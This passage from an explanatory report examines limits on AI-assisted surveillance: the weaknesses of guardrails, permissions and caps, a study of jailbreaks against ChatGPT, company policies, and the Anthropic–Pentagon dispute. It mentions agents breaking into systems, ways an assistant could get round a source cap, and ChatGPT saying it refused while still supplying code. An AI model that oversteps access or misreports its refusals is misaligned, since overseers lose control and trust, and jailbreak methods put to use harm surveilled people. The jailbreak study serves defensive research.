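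Bengio and colleagues concede that a user could turn a Scientist AI into an agent, deliberately or by accident, by repeatedly asking it what an agent would do to reach a goal, carrying out the answers and feeding back the results. Whether a Scientist AI seeks information therefore depends on who or what carries out its suggestions. An official who reads the suggestions can reject them, but a program would act on them much faster, so an agency in a hurry would be tempted to leave the official out.

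Their remedy is a *guardrail*, a second copy of the system that estimates the probability of harm from each question or answer and blocks those above a threshold. This could fail when harm builds up gradually. If the threshold is 1 per cent and each of 200 requests has an independent 0.5 per cent chance of causing harm, the guardrail would pass them all, yet the chance that at least one causes harm is 63 per cent. Surveillance often builds up this way, so the guardrail would have to assess the whole series of requests.

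The design also does nothing to limit inference. One of its purposes is to estimate the probability of unobserved causes, and with Nora's records it could estimate the probability that she is ill. Bengio and colleagues name several possible abuses, such as modelling voters to suppress opposition, and say that technical measures will not be enough without laws and treaties.

### Permissions, logs and caps

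Many customers want an AI that can act, so they will not accept one that is isolated or only answers questions. They can still use simpler limits, for example on an AI assistant that processes a council's parking permit applications.

| Limit | In the council's system | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow permissions | The assistant can read one applicant's file until it has dealt with the application | It cannot notice that two applicants have claimed the same car |
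| Logged queries | A separate program records every search and the reason for it | Staff must spend time checking the log, which is itself a sensitive record |
| A cap on sources | The assistant can consult at most three databases about one person | It misses a fraud that shows up only when someone compares four |

Narrow permissions prevent the most harm, because an AI assistant cannot misuse a file it cannot open. They are also the most annoying, because the assistant has to keep asking for access. An employee who gets 40 requests a day will probably start approving them without reading them.

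Logs don't directly prevent improper searches, but auditors can use them to catch people and programs that break the rules often. If an auditor checks a random 2 per cent of searches, a single improper search will probably escape notice, while someone who makes 100 has an 87 per cent chance of having at least one checked. The auditor must also be able to recognise an improper search, which is hard if the stated reason is just "investigation".

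A cap on sources directly limits linking, but it is crude because it counts all sources equally. Location records and clinic appointments together can reveal more about a person than five parking databases would. An assistant could also get around the cap by consulting three databases in one task and three others in the next, so the council would have to count the sources consulted about each person across all tasks.

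The software that holds the records should enforce all these limits. If the council only tells the assistant to stay out of the tax files, the limit depends on the assistant obeying. A knowledge-maximising AI would have a reason to look for a way in, and so might an AI with another goal, like the agents that broke into Hugging Face.

### What ChatGPT would help with

None of these measures would stop someone from asking a chatbot to help build a surveillance system. Suppliers train their models to refuse some of these requests. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (Hussain, 2026) tested how well this training works, using 110 requests in seven categories, including planning camera networks, targeting individuals, inferring private facts and spreading disinformation. Half the requests were in plain language and half were *jailbreaks*, which try to get round the model's training by disguising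 the request or putting pressure on the model.

The tests ran between March and May 2026 on the free public version of ChatGPT, with no account and a new session each time. A person read every answer and judged whether it gave substantive help.

| Requests | Substantive help | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 55 in plain language | 33 | 60% |
| 55 jailbreaks | 40 | 73% |
| All 110 | 73 | 66% |

Eight of the 22 plain requests that had failed succeeded when a standard jailbreak phrase came before them. ChatGPT helped with 80 per cent of the requests about physical infrastructure, such as camera networks, but only 44 per cent of those about disinformation and censorship. Of the 40 jailbreaks that worked, 35 produced answers that did not mention law, policy or ethics or suggest a less intrusive alternative. In three other cases, ChatGPT said it was refusing but then supplied code for a narrower version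 of the task.

These rates do not measure how often ChatGPT helps people who want to spy on others. Hussain chose the requests to explore what the chatbot might produce, partly by testing jailbreaks and keeping kinds that worked, and says they are not a representative sample. Some could have come from an engineer doing ordinary work, since airports and shopping centres also need camera networks. The plain requests and the jailbreaks concerned different tasks, so the gap between 60 and 73 per cent does not measure how much jailbreaking helps. Each request ran only once on its own, and OpenAI does not disclose which model the public website was using.

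The human labels for which answers counted as help seem fairly reliable, since two other AI models, each working from two sets of instructions, agreed with them on 85 to 96 per cent of the answers. One of these models, Anthropic's Claude, had also helped to write the requests, which is a weakness. The study gives good evidence that a determined user could get help from ChatGPT that spring, but little evidence about how much that help added to what the user could have found in a textbook.

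### What the companies forbid

AI companies also publish rules for their customers. The rules below come from the companies' general policies, and customers with special contracts may have different terms.

| Company and version | What it forbids | Main exception |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, October 2025 | Monitoring or profiling people's private information without their authorisation; live face recognition by police in public places | National-security work that OpenAI has approved |
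| Anthropic, September 2025 | Tracking people's location, emotions or communications without their consent; predictive policing | Adjusted terms for selected government customers |
| Google, December 2024 | Tracking or monitoring people without their consent | Uses whose public benefit, in Google's view, outweighs the harm |
| Meta, for its Llama models | Collecting or inferring private information without a legal right to do so | Whatever the law allows |

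Meta's rule adds little to the law. A company that lawfully bought Nora's location history could use Llama to analyse it. The other three policies are stricter because they require the person's consent, and hardly anyone in a data broker's files has agreed to such an analysis. OpenAI's list resembles the EU AI Act's list of banned practices, but it also applies to customers outside the EU.

To enforce any of these rules, including a ban on surveillance, a company has to monitor its own users by having software or staff examine their conversations. It will still miss some abuses. Hussain cites a report that attackers used Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, to break into Mexican government systems and take data about more than 100 million people.

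### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Governments are the hardest customers to restrict. The Pentagon began using Anthropic's Claude in March 2025 under a special usage policy. According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, Anthropic says that the Pentagon insisted that September on having Claude available for "all lawful uses". The company agreed to drop every restriction except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon kills without a human decision.

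According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, ordered his department in January 2026 to put "any lawful use" terms into its AI contracts. On 24 February he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave him until the 27th to accept the terms, which Anthropic refused on the 26th.

The Pentagon argued that it must be free to use technology it acquires for any lawful purpose, and that private suppliers should not dictate military operations, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*. This is a serious argument, because voters can remove a government but have no say over who runs Anthropic, and a commander cannot easily plan around software that may refuse an order.

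The department also said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which it called illegal. If so, Anthropic's first restriction would not have stopped the department from doing anything it wanted to do. But the two sides seem to have meant different things by the term. Amodei was also concerned about legal surveillance, such as using AI to combine personal records that agencies buy without a warrant, and a promise to use Claude only lawfully would not have ruled that out.

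The government could have bought another company's AI. Instead, President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a *supply-chain risk*, a label the government had previously used only for foreign adversaries. He also required military contractors to cut commercial ties with Anthropic. In March the Pentagon issued formal notices under two laws and ordered its staff to remove Claude within 180 days. Anthropic challenged one designation in California and the other in Washington, D.C.

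### Two courts and two laws

Judge Rita Lin decided the California case on 27 August 2026, ruling for Anthropic on four of its five claims. She called the measures "illegal and baseless" and found that officials had violated the company's right to free speech by punishing it for publicly criticising the government. They had also given it no notice or chance to respond.

Lin rejected the claim that Anthropic kept a back door into models it had supplied for national-security systems. According to MeriTalk, she pointed out that only days before the designation, Hegseth had proposed using emergency powers to compel Anthropic to supply its technology. He would probably not have wanted its software in military systems if he thought the company was a saboteur. Lin also overturned decisions by eight other agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, but did not rule the same way for five agencies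 where the record showed no final decision.

Lin's ruling leaves the original disagreement unresolved. It does not require the Pentagon to buy Claude or accept Anthropic's restrictions, and the department may lawfully switch suppliers. She also did not have to decide whether the surveillance Anthropic feared would be legal. According to a Pentagon official, the department had already completed about two-thirds of its move to other suppliers, including OpenAI and Google, by June.

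On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* attributes the different rulings mainly to the wording of the laws. The law in Lin's case concerns the risk that an "adversary" will compromise a system. The law in the Washington case covers sabotage or other manipulation by "any person", so the majority did not need to find that Anthropic meant any harm. The majority's question was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

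Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks. The majority of the judges thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that the company would design Claude to refuse work the department considered authorised and necessary. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the model after delivery, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), but the judges thought it was enough that the company had trained the model and could in theory send updates. On this reading, building limits into a model, the most dependable way to restrict its use, is also a legal ground for excluding its supplier.

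The courts also disagreed about why the Pentagon acted. Lin attributed the action to Anthropic's public criticism, while the Washington majority attributed it to the company's refusal to accept a contract term. Both rulings can stand for now. The Pentagon may keep Claude out of its systems and the work contractors do for it, but Lin's order still blocks the broader demand that contractors cut their ties with Anthropic.

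On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the majority had turned a law aimed at hostile foreigners into one that could reach every government contractor, and that American companies now risk punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government replied on 18 November that the case raises no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse predicted that the full court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

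### The terms OpenAI accepted

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon within about a day of Hegseth's deadline, accepting use for all lawful purposes with some restrictions. Its first published wording ruled out "unconstrained" monitoring of Americans' private information, and critics replied that this would permit monitoring with a few constraints. In early March OpenAI announced stronger terms, under which the Pentagon would not intentionally use the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, including through personal data bought from companies. Intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency would need a separate agreement.

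The clause about bought data goes further than current law clearly does, and it addresses the practice that worried Amodei. However, the word "intentionally" may exempt Americans' messages that an agency collects while watching foreigners. Foreigners themselves get no such protection from these terms, and they got none from Anthropic's. The terms also bind only the Pentagon, not the immigration and police agencies that buy most of the data described earlier. Outsiders cannot check whether the Pentagon follows them, especially on classified networks.

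The Pentagon accepted restrictions from OpenAI similar to those it had refused from Anthropic. One explanation is that OpenAI tied its restrictions to existing law, so the government could present them as rules it already followed, whereas Anthropic wanted a separate prohibition.

### When the seller has no say

EFF argued during the dispute that people's privacy should not depend on a few powerful executives and officials, and it wants Congress to set the limits. The dispute supports this view. Anthropic kept its restriction and lost the customer, and OpenAI rewrote its terms within days. A new chief executive could rewrite them again, and the Americans these clauses protect would have no right to object.

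Company policies are weaker still for *open-weight* models, whose developers publish the numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone with suitable computers can download one and run it privately. The developer cannot read the requests, close the user's account or send an update that blocks a new abuse. Users can also retrain the model to remove its refusals. Its licence may still forbid surveillance, but the developer has to find out about a breach before it can sue, and suing a foreign police force is unlikely to achieve much. Surveillance does not always need the best model either, and a city could use a fairly modest one to produce short descriptions of its camera footage.

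In February 2025 OpenAI closed accounts, apparently run from China, whose users had asked ChatGPT to help debug a tool for finding human-rights protests on social media. The tool was supposed to pass what it found to the Chinese authorities. OpenAI's investigators believed the tool ran on a version of Meta's Llama, which the tool's developers could keep using after they lost their ChatGPT accounts.
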